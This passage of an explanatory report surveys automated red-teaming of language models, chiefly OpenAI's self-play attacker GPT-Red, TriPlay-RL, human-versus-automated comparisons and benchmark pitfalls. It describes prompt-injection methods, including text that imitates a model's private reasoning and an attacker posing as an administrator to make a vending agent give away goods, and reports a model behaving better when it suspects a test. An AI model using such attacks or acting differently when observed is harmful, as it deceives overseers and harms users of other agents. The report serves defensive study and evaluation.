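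Wallace and colleagues judged these checks highly effective, but they relied on a qualitative assessment and gave no error rate. Some of their examples show how hard the checking is. In one, the defender's instructions banned symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the scoring program would count as a violation. They list such ambiguous cases among their attackers' common tricks. Such a success exposes a badly written rule or a faulty judge, but it is little evidence of whether the defender would send someone's private data to a stranger.

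The second condition in step 6, finishing the original task, keeps the defender useful. If the reward depended on resisting attacks alone, a defender could earn it every time by ignoring all web pages and emails. The shop's chatbot, for example, could avoid obeying malicious reviews by never using any reviews. The attacker would also stop learning, because every attack would fail and the rewards would not distinguish better attacks from worse ones.

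For the same reason, the two rewards are usually not exact opposites. For example, an injection might fail to make the chatbot leak an address but confuse it so much that it can't answer the customer's question. Neither model earns its reward in that case, because the attacker missed its goal and the defender didn't finish its task.

To get enough different tasks, OpenAI converted exercises it already used to train its models in ordinary skills, including web browsing, email and calendars, programming, and using tools from outside developers. This made the attacks resemble what the models would meet in normal work, and OpenAI can add new attack scenarios whenever it adds new skills.

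### Why one defender was not enough

In early trials, Wallace and colleagues trained the attacker against a single defender, and it often settled on a narrow class of attacks, as the 2022 attacker had with its questions about invisibility. A defender that is also being trained will eventually learn to block those attacks, but the attacker can still switch from one narrow class to another without ever using several at a time.

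Wallace and colleagues therefore trained the attacker against many defenders, including some that strongly resisted different kinds of attack. A trick that works on one defender may fail against the next, so the attacker gets more reward by probing each defender for its particular weakness.

They showed the effect with nine defenders that did not change during training. They then tried the attacks found against each defender on the other eight, where the attacks often worked less well. This suggests that the attacker had fitted its attacks to individual models, but it is less direct evidence that the attacks were varied. Wallace and colleagues say that the finished GPT-Red's attacks differ strongly even within one scenario, but they base this on reading the attacks and don't give a diversity score like those Beutel and colleagues used.

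Self-play found at least one kind of attack that was new to the researchers. Many language models write private reasoning notes before they act, and the attack inserts text that imitates those notes, so that the model treats the attacker's instruction as its own earlier conclusion. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, who compared the attack to telling someone that 1 + 1 = 3 and that they have already checked. It appeared only later in training, after simpler attacks such as plain orders to ignore previous instructions. This partly answers the question that GOAT left open, whether software can devise new kinds of attack as well as recombine known ones. However, Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that another research group discovered the same attack at about the same time, so human researchers could find it too.

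### Does training the attacker help?

An attacker and a defender that train together could cycle through the same strategies without either improving. The attacker learns a trick, the defender learns to block it, the attacker moves on, and the defender forgets the first defence. Wallace and colleagues checked for this by saving copies of both models throughout a run and testing attackers from each stage against defenders from other stages. Later attackers were better at breaking nearly all the defenders, old and new, so the attacker was improving overall and not just adapting to its current opponent.

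They also trained attackers against a fixed defender. These attackers did better against that defender but worse against others, and were more likely to repeat one strategy.

For the developer, the more important comparison is between the defenders that each kind of attacker produces. Wallace and colleagues trained defenders against three attackers:

- a frozen attacker, meaning one that does not learn, which wrote attacks from written instructions;
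- a frozen attacker that could also refine its attacks with the query tool;
- an attacker that learned through self-play.

They then measured how well the defenders resisted direct injections not used in training. The defenders trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust.

These controlled experiments used a narrower set of tasks and a smaller GPT-5 model as the defender. They support the method but don't show how much each part of it contributed to the final GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained on a far larger scale.

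One test of the finished model comes closer to isolating the effect of training. Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with an ordinary GPT-5.5, the model it was originally copied from, and gave both the same tools and the same ten tasks. In each task, the attacker tried to make a programming agent running on the smaller GPT-5.4 mini reveal private data. Both attackers could choose the order of the tasks and apply lessons from one to the next. They made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to break harder ones. Each attacker had three independent runs, enough to show a consistent difference on these ten tasks but not to estimate its size on others.

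GPT-Red also attacked a vending machine business in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent built by the company Andon Labs. After practising on a simulation, it posed as an administrator and got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. This is useful evidence that attacks can carry over from a simulation to a working product, although OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), notes that the simulation closely mirrored the real system. Few outside attackers would have such a good copy to practise on.

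In another test, OpenAI copied scenarios from a public competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe. GPT-Red found working attacks in 84% of these scenarios, compared with 13% for the human competitors.

### A smaller study by another group

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat these experiments exactly, because the company keeps GPT-Red private. Its stated reason, that the model has learned to do harm, is sensible. But other groups can test the method on public models. Tan, Yu and colleagues did so in *TriPlay-RL* (2026), some months before OpenAI's announcement. The team, from Peking University, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the company Qiyuan Tech, used Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Their attacks were disguised requests for harmful content, a type of attack that GPT-Red's training covered less.

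TriPlay-RL trains the judge along with the attacker and the defender, updating one at a time. All three start as copies of the same model. The attacker's reward rises when attacks succeed against several defending models and when the disguised request keeps its original meaning, and it falls when an attack resembles earlier successful ones. The defender gets −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a bare refusal and 1 for a safe and helpful reply, so, as in GPT-Red, it can't get the full reward by refusing everything.

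Tan and colleagues measured how a changing opponent affects the variety of attacks, which Wallace and colleagues described but did not measure. They trained four versions of the attacker, with and without the training loop that updates the defender and the judge, and with and without the penalty for similar attacks. Their diversity score combines overlap in wording (Self-BLEU) with similarity of embeddings, and a higher score means more variety. The last two columns give the attack success rate against a weakly defended model from NVIDIA and a better defended one from Meta.

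| Version of the attacker | Diversity | Success on Nemotron Nano 8B | Success on Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loop and penalty | 0.588 | 85.4% | 6.6% |
| Training loop only | 0.514 | 90.9% | 6.0% |
| Penalty only | 0.156 | 95.1% | 2.8% |
| Neither | 0.004 | 98.2% | 0.2% |

Without either measure, the attacker repeated fixed templates, which worked almost every time on the weak model and almost never on the stronger one. (The text of *TriPlay-RL* gives a 2.8% success rate on the stronger model, but its table gives 0.2% and lists 2.8% for the version with only the penalty.) The training loop increased variety much more than the penalty did, which supports OpenAI's view that a changing opponent forces the attacker to keep exploring. Because the loop also updates the judge, the experiment doesn't show that the whole effect comes from the defender. Even the best version of the attacker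 succeeded against Llama only 6.6% of the time.

In a separate test, attackers trained against several defenders succeeded more often on all three test models than attackers trained against only one. This agrees with Wallace and colleagues' experience.

The defenders also improved. On JailbreakBench, the public set of harmful requests that Pavlova and colleagues used for GOAT, the attack success rate against the 14-billion-parameter defender fell from 31.5% to 4.6%. Its scores on tests of science, mathematics, programming and following instructions all changed by no more than about one percentage point. The smaller models' scores rose or fell by up to 2.6 points.

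The judge is the weaker part of the study. After training, the 14-billion-parameter judge sorted 98.2% of test replies correctly into unsafe replies, refusals and helpful answers, only slightly more than the 97.0% it managed before training. The 8-billion-parameter judge reached only 64.3%, and the smallest 56.2%. The test replies were probably easier than average, because Tan and colleagues kept only those that two labelling methods agreed on. They warn that this kind of loop may amplify the judge's errors from round to round, since both other models learn from its verdicts. OpenAI reduced this risk for many direct injections by using simple programs as judges, for example to check whether a reply contains a secret number. The Chinese example shows that programs make mistakes too.

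### The effect on GPT-5.6

To make its products more robust, OpenAI trained GPT-Red against its earlier models, up to and including GPT-5.5. It then used GPT-Red to write attacks and included these in the training of GPT-5.6, which it released in July 2026. OpenAI had already used weaker predecessors of GPT-Red for several earlier models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to Wallace and colleagues, or GPT-5.3 according to OpenAI's announcement.

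The largest reported gain was against the attacks that imitate a model's reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. Wallace and colleagues chose GPT-5.1 for comparison because it had substantial training against injections, but none with attacks from strong automated attackers. The test attacks came from an attacker that had specialised in this one class, so the result shows that OpenAI largely fixed a weakness it knew about, but not how GPT-5.6 would do against a class that nobody has found yet.

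To test how well the training carried over to harder attacks, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one set of tasks from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of advanced programming tasks. On these tests, GPT-5.6 succeeded between just over 50% and 89% of the time. Although this is a good result for attacks stronger than those it had trained on, and some of the failures may be scoring errors, it is much less reassuring than 95.9%.

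OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, or one in 2,000. This rate is an average over single attempts in test scenarios that OpenAI kept out of training. An attacker who can keep trying has better odds. If each attempt independently had this chance of success, 1,000 attempts would produce at least one success about 39% of the time.

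Indirect injections succeeded against Sol 3.77% of the time on average, about 75 times the rate for direct injections. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports these figures, which OpenAI added to its documentation in August. The indirect rate is more relevant for a chatbot that reads product reviews. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* points out that at such a rate, a sizable number of attacks would succeed over hundreds or thousands of attempts. However, these tests omit the safeguards that OpenAI places around its models in real products, so Wallace and colleagues expect real attackers to succeed less often.

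None of these comparisons isolates GPT-Red's contribution. GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways, and a more capable model might recognise more attacks without any special training. Comparing GPT-5.6 with a copy trained without GPT-Red's attacks would isolate the effect, but training the copy would be very expensive, and Wallace and colleagues don't report such a test. They say that GPT-Red has had less training on images, attacks spread over several turns, and requests for forbidden content, so its results are weaker evidence of safety in those areas. OpenAI says the training did not make GPT-5.6 less capable or more likely to refuse legitimate requests, but its announcement gives no figures.

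### Evidence from outside OpenAI

OpenAI developed the attacker, the defenders and the product, and it designed and scored most of the tests, so the same blind spot could affect all of them. If GPT-Red never generates a certain kind of attack, GPT-5.6 won't train on it and the tests that use GPT-Red won't include it. TechRepublic concluded that independent testing was still needed to find out whether the gains carry over to other applications. No outside replication of the GPT-Red experiments seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

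The closest thing to an outside check is a benchmark of indirect injections from Gray Swan, the security company behind the public competition, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for models from several companies. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time, compared with 20.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol was the first model trained on attacks from the finished GPT-Red, yet it was hardly more robust on this benchmark than GPT-5.5. This may be partly because GPT-5.5 had already benefited from GPT-Red's predecessors, but OpenAI's own tests showed a clear improvement with every release.

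A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, close to the 3.77% in OpenAI's tests. If all scenarios were equally hard and the attempts independent, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 38% of the time, nearly twice the reported figure. The successes therefore seem concentrated in certain scenarios, where Sol fails repeatedly.

The results for the three versions of GPT-5.6 are harder to reconcile:

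| Version | OpenAI's indirect tests, average per attempt | Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

In OpenAI's tests, Luna was the most robust of the three models, by a small margin. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attackers succeeded against it more than twice as often as against Sol. The two columns measure different things, and the differences in OpenAI's column are small enough that the order may be due to chance. One possible explanation for the large gap on Gray Swan's benchmark is that Luna and Terra learned to resist GPT-Red's style of attack without becoming equally robust to attacks from other sources.

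The Gray Swan comparison has its own weakness, because the quoted results accompanied the release of Claude Opus 5, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Claude Opus 5 did best on the benchmark, with an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts. In a stronger check, a group with no product in the comparison would test GPT-5.5 and all three versions of GPT-5.6 with a new attacker that neither company had trained against.

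## Comparisons of human testers and automated attackers

A fair comparison of human testers and an attacker model would give both the same target, threat model, query budget and judge, so that only the writer of the attacks differs. None of the comparisons described here meets all these conditions. Automated attackers did better in two of them, people did better in one, and neither was clearly ahead in the oldest.

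### Human questions and Gopher's questions

The oldest comparison is part of the 2022 experiments on the Gopher chatbot. Perez and colleagues used the 2,598 conversation-opening questions in Bot-Adversarial Dialogue, a collection from an earlier project in which paid people tried to provoke chatbots. They took the same number of questions from each of their own automated methods, put them all to the chatbot, and scored the replies with one classifier.

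No set of questions was both more diverse and more difficult than another, where difficulty is the share of questions that got an offensive reply. The human questions were about as difficult and as varied as those of the reinforcement-learning attacker with the strongest penalty, which got offensive replies 13.9% of the time. Attackers with weaker penalties got offensive replies more often than people did, but their questions were less varied. The zero-shot attacker got them less often than people did, with more varied questions.

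The questions differed more in tone. Of the human questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the zero-shot questions and at most 19% of those from reinforcement learning. Returning an insult is a different fault from answering a polite question offensively, and a developer would probably fix the two differently. Perez and colleagues concluded that people and models concentrate on different failures.

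The conditions favoured the attacker models in two ways. The human testers had written their questions for other chatbots and couldn't adapt them to Gopher's replies, while every automated method except zero-shot generation used those replies. The comparison also kept only the opening question of each human conversation, although people can lead up to a failure over several turns.

A third problem could have biased the comparison in either direction. Perez and colleagues trained their classifier on the same human collection, so it may have judged replies to human questions more accurately than replies to Gopher's. The result also comes from a chatbot without modern safety training. When crowdworkers attacked Anthropic's models for *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, those trained with human feedback became harder to break as they grew from 2.7 to 52 billion parameters. The other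 three types of model showed no such trend.

### Attempts on Crucible

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) is a much larger comparison, based on records of how 1,674 users chose to attack language models in 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025. The challenges were on Crucible, a website run by the company Dreadnode, where users try to make a language model break a rule, for example by revealing a secret in its instructions or the contents of a hidden database table.

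For their main result, Mulla and colleagues grouped all of a user's attempts at a challenge and counted a success if the user ever solved it. Users who automated at least part of their work succeeded 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. Only 1.97% of single attempts succeeded.

| How the user worked on the challenge | Cases | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| By hand only | about 6,280 | 47.6% |
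| By hand and with software | 187 | 63.1% |
| With software only | 160 | 76.9% |

The paper gives 5.2% as the share of users who automated, but that figure matches the share of cases, since 347 of about 6,630 involved automation. In more than half of those 347, the user also worked by hand, and in the rest a person still had to write or choose the program. The study therefore compares people who used software with people who didn't.

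Mulla and colleagues had to infer who was using software. They divided each user's attempts into sessions, separated by pauses of more than five minutes. They labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then trained a classifier on these and other clear cases. They used two language models to review the sessions that the classifier flagged as likely automated. The models' classifications often differed, with Claude 3.7 identifying 580 automated sessions and GPT-4o identifying 881. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably labels some manual sessions as automated.

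This procedure identifies automation partly by persistence. It almost always counted someone who gave up after five messages as a manual user, and the number of requests was the classifier's most important feature. Part of the 22-point gap may therefore come from the difference between people who kept trying and people who stopped.

The paper reports an average of 472.5 attempts per automated session and 8.0 per manual session. The automated figure can't be an average over all 868 automated sessions, because they would then contain about 410,000 attempts, nearly twice the total in the study. If the manual average is right, automated sessions averaged about 72 attempts, which is still nine times the manual average.

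Crucible's users chose whether to automate their attacks. Those who did had to be able to run a program, although Crucible supplied sample code, and they were probably more skilled and more committed than the average user. Of all users, 41.1% never solved a challenge. Crucible's records can't be used to remove this difference in skill and commitment, but an experiment that assigned users to a method at random would remove it.

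Mulla and colleagues discuss another kind of selection. Users may automate mainly on hard challenges, because easy ones are quick to solve by hand. This doesn't seem to explain the gap in success rates. Averaging the paper's manual success rates for each challenge, weighted by how often people automated it, gives about 48%. This is almost exactly the overall manual rate, so the automated users were not working on an easier or harder mix of challenges.

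Manual users had a higher success rate than automated users on five of the 30 challenges. On the most popular of these, which involved extracting protected information, manual users succeeded 33% of the time and automated users 27%, but only about 17 people automated it. Between about two and 13 people automated each of the other four. Mulla and colleagues suggest that people do better when a challenge needs creative reasoning. This is plausible, but too few people automated these challenges to show it.

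People who succeeded by hand took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 minutes for those who used automation. The selection of challenges affects this comparison, because the easiest puzzles are quick to solve and not worth automating. The paper reports that manual solutions were 5.2 times faster, but its two medians give a ratio of almost eight.

Mulla and colleagues use "automated" broadly, mentioning brute force, pattern matching and evolutionary search, and their classification doesn't separate a script that works through variations from an attacker model. Their study therefore supports automated red-teaming in general rather than model-based red-teaming in particular, and its targets were older models, mostly GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open model Mixtral.

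### GPT-Red and the prompt injection contest

OpenAI's test on a copy of a public contest did use an attacker model, and it produced the widest gap of these comparisons. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%. Interpreting these figures requires knowing what the people in the contest were doing.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that Gray Swan ran with support from several AI developers and government institutes. The 464 contestants competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, an AI agent did a job for a user, such as sorting email, and the contestant controlled one piece of outside text that the agent would read.

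To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action, such as marking an urgent message as read, and give the user no sign in its final reply that anything was wrong. A program checked the action and a language model scored the reply. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement whether its copy of the contest kept the requirement about the reply, which would make attacks harder.

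Contestants could read the conversation up to the point of the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause. They saw the agent's reply to each attempt before deciding whether to submit the attack for judging. However, they didn't know which model they were attacking, because the organisers hid the names. GPT-Red could also query its target, and it could concentrate on GPT-5.1, while the contestants spread their efforts over 13 models. GPT-5.1 was included only in the second of the two main rounds and received fewer attempts than any other model.

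The meaning of the 13% is unclear. The announcement calls it a share of scenarios, while the paper by Wallace and colleagues calls the same comparison an average attack success rate. The contest's own data allow three calculations:

| Measure of the contestants' success | Result |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks as a share of all attempts, all models | 3.2% |
| Successful attacks as a share of attacks submitted for judging, all models | 12.8% |
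| Scenarios in which people broke GPT-5.1 | at least 35% |

The last figure comes from a benchmark that Dziemian and colleagues built from successful attacks. It contains 109 attacks that worked on GPT-5.1, with at most nine from any scenario, so people must have broken the model in at least 13 scenarios. The two main rounds had 37 scenarios in total, so the minimum success rate is 35% of scenarios. If the round that included GPT-5.1 had only half of them, the minimum would be about 70%.

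The 13% therefore can't be the share of scenarios in which contestants broke GPT-5.1. It isn't a share of attempts either, because the rates for individual models ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. The share of submitted attacks is close to 13% but covers all 13 models, so the match may be a coincidence.

Another possibility is that OpenAI reran existing human attacks and measured how often they worked. Wallace and colleagues say that their data consisted of scenarios with human-written attacks, which they removed so that the models could write new ones. Many of those human attacks may have been aimed at models other than GPT-5.1. This would also explain why GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human rate with a single attack and no chance to query the target. That result is otherwise surprising, because a model in that position should do worse than people who can watch the target respond. People who wrote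 their attacks for other models would not have had GPT-5.1's responses to work from either.

If this explanation is right, the test compared attacks that GPT-Red had tailored to GPT-5.1 with attacks that people had mostly tailored to other targets. GPT-Red may still be the better attacker, since its 84% success rate is high and GPT-5.5 did worse even with the same query tool. But the result doesn't show that people who tried to break GPT-5.1 failed in 87% of scenarios.

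GPT-Red might also have had an advantage if it had practised on GPT-5.1, but it seems not to have. Wallace and colleagues don't list its training opponents, but they mention replaying its attacks on "held-out GPT versions, including earlier models through GPT-5.2", and OpenAI's announcement presents the contest as a test on new scenarios and targets. GPT-Red had still practised on close relatives of GPT-5.1, and its attacks succeeded up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models.

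Wallace and colleagues caution that the result doesn't make GPT-Red better than people in every respect, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red didn't cover. The contest couldn't test this, since its organisers had fixed the scenarios and goals beforehand.

OpenAI later ran human attacks from the contest against GPT-5.6. None worked, though the scoring program wrongly counted one as a success. GPT-Red still succeeded in a few per cent of its attempts. This again compares fixed attacks with an attacker that can adapt, so it does not show how well the same people would do if they could develop new attacks against GPT-5.6.

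### Human experts and multi-turn conversations

Human testers did better than automated attacks in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), a study from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. The researchers hired experienced red-teamers to attack language models with four different defences against harmful requests. The red-teamers used an ordinary chat window and could talk to the model for several turns. The researchers also ran six automated attacks on the same defences.

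The human attacks succeeded much more often than the automated ones. The resulting dataset contains 537 successful conversations, with an average of more than five human messages each. One of the defences used unlearning, a kind of training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but the red-teamers still got the model to give biological information that it was supposed to have lost.

However, the human testers also had more turns than the automated attackers. Developers at the time mostly tested their defences with single-message attacks, and few automated methods could conduct a conversation. The people may have done better because they were human, because they had more turns, or both. Separating these explanations would require a group of people limited to one message, or an attacker model with the same chat window.

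Attackers such as GOAT and GPT-Red, which adapt to the target's replies, have since closed part of that gap, so the 2024 result is weak evidence about the attackers of 2026. It is better evidence about how to test defences, because a developer who relied on the six automated attacks would have overestimated all four defences. A developer could make the same mistake with any attacker model that lacks an ability real attackers have.

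### Constitutional AI as a case of replacement

Anthropic has described one of its methods as replacing human red-teaming with model-based red-teaming. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), a model answers a harmful request, criticises its own answer according to written principles, and revises it. Anthropic then trains the model on the revised answers to make it safer. The red-teaming supplies the harmful requests for this training.

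The researchers used 182,831 such requests. People wrote 42,496 of them for the crowdworker project behind *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, and a language model given a few examples generated the other 140,335 (77%). The training also used 135,296 prompts, all written by people, to keep the trained model helpful.

Anthropic replaced people more fully as judges. In the usual method, crowdworkers choose the better of two answers, and the developer trains the model to produce answers that people would prefer. Here a language model made the choices about harm, as the subtitle *Harmlessness from AI Feedback* indicates, while people still made those about helpfulness. The evaluation also still relied partly on human choices, because the models that scored the revised answers had learned only from human feedback.

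*Constitutional AI* therefore describes a partial replacement of human testers in training rather than a comparison of human and automated testers. The counts show who wrote the requests, but not whether the model's requests exposed failures that the crowdworkers' requests had missed. A developer could reasonably conclude that a language model can extend a human collection with little extra human work, since a few examples produced 140,335 more requests. The counts don't justify dropping the human collection or skipping human testing before release.

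### What people and models each found

The Gopher experiments show the clearest difference between what human testers and automated attackers found. The human testers concentrated on provoking the chatbot, while the attacker model also found offensive replies to small talk. People with limited time to break a chatbot are unlikely to spend it on polite questions.

Persistence gave automated attackers a similar advantage on Crucible. One automated session reached a hidden database table on its 614th attempt. Most people would have given up long before then. Two of the 30 challenges were solved only by users with software, although only about 20 people had tried them by hand. On another challenge, a person learned something from each reply and succeeded after 12 attempts by presenting the request as a harmless game.

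A few contestants accounted for much of what people found in the prompt injection contest. The 50 most active made about 88% of the attempts. One person's template worked, with only small changes, in 21 scenarios and against nine models. A company that hires five testers may not get someone like that, so one human exercise is a poor guide to what people in general can find.

Human testers and automated attackers both found the attack that imitates a model's own reasoning. Contestants used it in late 2025. Dziemian and colleagues sorted all the attempts into 27 strategies, and this one had the highest success rate, at 4.3%, though many others reached between 3% and 4%.

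Earlier attacker models made such discoveries less often. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI*, which introduced the work of Beutel and colleagues, describes automated attackers as often repeating known strategies or producing new attacks that don't work. GPT-Red is evidence that training on a much larger scale can reduce this problem, but not that the problem is gone.

Human testers are also better placed to recognise new kinds of harm, an advantage that these comparisons could hardly measure. On Crucible and in the contest, the organisers decided in advance what counted as a success. The tester who noticed that the shop's chatbot confirms customers' email addresses would have scored nothing, because nobody had listed that as a failure. Recognising a new kind of harm often takes knowledge of the setting, such as how a hospital works or which rumours are dangerous in a particular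 country. An attacker model can also suggest possible harms, but someone still has to decide which of them matter.

None of these studies lists, for a single target, which failures only people found, which only the attacker found, and which both found. The overlap would help estimate how many failures nobody has found. Suppose the shop's testers find 20 different faults and an attacker model finds 30. If six are the same, the model has found 30% of the faults the testers found. If it has also found about 30% of all faults, the total is about 100, and the two methods together have missed more than half. If 18 are the same, the same calculation gives a total of about 33, of which the two methods have found 32.

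The calculation assumes that the testers and the attacker model search independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. In practice, both are likely to find the easy ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low, so the shop should treat 33 as a minimum. A large overlap might also mean that the attacker model learned its methods from the same published attacks that the testers had read.

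## Fixed benchmarks and tests made from red-teaming results

Human testers and attacker models are hard to compare partly because each writes different tests. A fixed benchmark avoids this problem by giving every model the same items.

Suppose the shop runs its 500 messages on two versions of its chatbot. The old version leaks on 30 of them and the new version on 20. If the shop had sent each version a different set of 500 messages, this would be weak evidence of improvement, because two equally leaky versions would differ by at least this much about 15% of the time. With identical messages, the shop can compare the results message by message. Perhaps 18 messages caused a leak in both versions, 12 only in the old one and 2 only in the new one. If the versions were equally leaky, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.3% of the time. The shop also finds two possible new leaks,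 which it couldn't see from the totals.

An adaptive attacker model can't provide this comparison, because it writes different messages for each version of the chatbot. If its success rate falls, the chatbot may have improved, or the attacker may have happened to write weaker messages.

### Settings and silent models

Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) describes the company's trouble with supposedly simple benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from mathematics to law. Relabelling the options from (A) to (1), or adding a space before the answer, could change a model's accuracy by about 5%. Developers also ran the test in different ways, some of which raised scores. Some questions had the wrong answer marked as correct, or had no correct answer.

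Newer models may be less sensitive to brackets, but testers still have to choose the instructions, the format and the number of attempts. Two published scores are comparable only if these choices match, but the same settings may not suit every model. Stanford University's HELM, a collection of benchmarks, used one format for all models, while Anthropic had trained its Claude models on a different one. As a result, Claude sometimes gave uncharacteristic replies, and Anthropic considered Claude's HELM scores misleading.

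BBQ, another benchmark Anthropic has used, measures how far a model relies on social stereotypes, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Some of Anthropic's models scored 0 because they weren't answering the questions. Its researchers thought they had made progress until one of BBQ's developers asked whether the models were answering.

Safety benchmarks are especially prone to this mistake, since a model that refuses everything never gives a harmful answer. Testers can detect the problem by also sending harmless requests and counting the refusals. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* of April 2026 includes both measures for Muse Spark, the language model behind the company's Meta AI assistant. Attempts to get help with cyber misuse succeeded 9.0% of the time against the model alone and 8.2% against the whole assistant. But the assistant also refused harmless cybersecurity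 requests more often, at 17.6% in Thinking mode and 30.3% in the faster Instant mode, compared with 11.0% for the model alone. These figures suggest that the assistant's extra safeguards improved safety slightly but reduced usefulness much more.

### Leaked answers and saturation in 2026

Meta's results also include a probable case of leaked answers. On MLE-bench, which tests AI agents on past machine-learning competitions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 52.0 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.7, compared with 18.6 for GPT-5.4 and 15.8 for Meta's Muse Spark. When Meta inspected records of the runs, the two leading models seemed to be recalling winning solutions in some competitions. Meta had an interest in this explanation because its own model came last. The two leading models may well be better at engineering too, but it's impossible to tell by how much from scores that include competitions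 whose solutions they seem to remember.

WMDP-Cyber, which tests knowledge that could help with cyberattacks, is in effect saturated for comparing the four models, which all scored between 89.8% and 90.5%. Formatting alone once changed MMLU scores by much more than that 0.7-point range. The models' practical abilities still differ widely. On CyBench, where a model has to solve hacking challenges, Muse Spark scored 65.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.0%, although the second figure comes from Anthropic and covers only 37 of the 40 challenges.

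### Models that recognise a test

A benchmark without leaks or saturation can still mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. To measure this evaluation awareness, Meta used a language model to search Muse Spark's written reasoning for any suspicion of being tested. On public benchmarks, it found such suspicion in an average of 17.6% of samples, compared with 1.0% on Meta's internal tests. (The summary of Meta's report gives 19.8% and 2.0%, but the detailed results support the lower figures.)

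The size of the gap depends on the averaging method. The 17.6% average gives equal weight to six public evaluations, including two versions of DeceptionBench, a test of whether models deceive. About 36% of samples showed suspicion on each version of DeceptionBench, compared with an average of 8.6% on the other four evaluations. Weighting every sample equally gives rates of 9.9% for the public evaluations and 1.2% for the internal ones.

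The public tests still led to suspicion far more often. Meta suggests that Muse Spark may have learned about them from public discussion in its training data, or that the internal scenarios looked more realistic. Several public tests concern deception or impossible tasks, while the internal ones concern users' intentions and flattery, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of publication.

Meta then compared the model's behaviour with and without signs of suspicion, and found a statistically significant difference in three of 20 alignment evaluations. In all three, the model behaved better when it suspected a test. On AbstentionBench, which includes questions that a model should decline to answer, Muse Spark correctly declined in 82% of the samples with signs of suspicion and 57% of the others. Only 8.5% of samples showed suspicion, so they raised the overall score only from about 57% to 59%.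 The difference may have another cause, since a question that obviously has no answer may both look more like a test and be easier to decline.

A model's written reasoning gives only a lower bound on how often it recognises a test, because it can recognise one without mentioning it. Apollo Research, an outside organisation, ran its own alignment evaluations on Muse Spark and observed the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had found in any model. Meta found no evidence of such awareness in its tests of dangerous capabilities, so the problem seems to affect some kinds of test much more than others.

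### Old and new attacks on GPT-5.6

OpenAI's two tests of GPT-5.6 on scenarios from the 2025 prompt injection contest show why developers need both stored and new attacks. Wallace and colleagues reran human attacks from the contest in one test and had GPT-Red write new ones in the other:

| | Stored human attacks | New attacks by GPT-Red |
|---|---|---|
| Models the attacks were written for | Models in the 2025 contest | GPT-5.6 |
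| Could the attacker adapt to GPT-5.6? | No | Yes, by querying it and revising |
| Result | No successes, after correction of one grading error | Success in under 4% of attempts |
| What could change the result in a later test | A change in the target | A change in the target or the attacker |

The replay result applies to a particular collection of texts. Software engineers would call such a replay a regression test, which checks that an old fault has not returned. OpenAI can run it on every future GPT model, and if one of the attacks starts working again, OpenAI will know which one.

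If the stored set was reasonably large, luck probably doesn't explain the difference between the two results. If each stored attack had a 4% chance of success, 100 independent attacks would all fail less than 2% of the time. But contestants often reused their own or each other's ideas, so 100 stored attacks may provide much less evidence than 100 independent ones. Wallace and colleagues describe the set as attacks on function calling, in which a model uses outside programs, so the replay may not cover the contest's separate settings for coding and for operating a computer.

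Stored attacks also tend to look weaker when rerun, even if defences haven't improved. Testers usually save an attack because it worked once, and some of those successes were lucky. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), researchers generated ten replies to each stored prompt and scored each reply from 0 to 1. Most prompts received the same score every time, but nearly one in five received both the lowest and the highest possible score, so a single replay of one of those prompts could give either verdict.

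Testers can allow for this by running each stored attack several times on both the old and new models. If an attack works 30% of the time on the old model and never on the new one, the improvement is 30 percentage points, even though the attack was recorded as a success when it was added to the collection.

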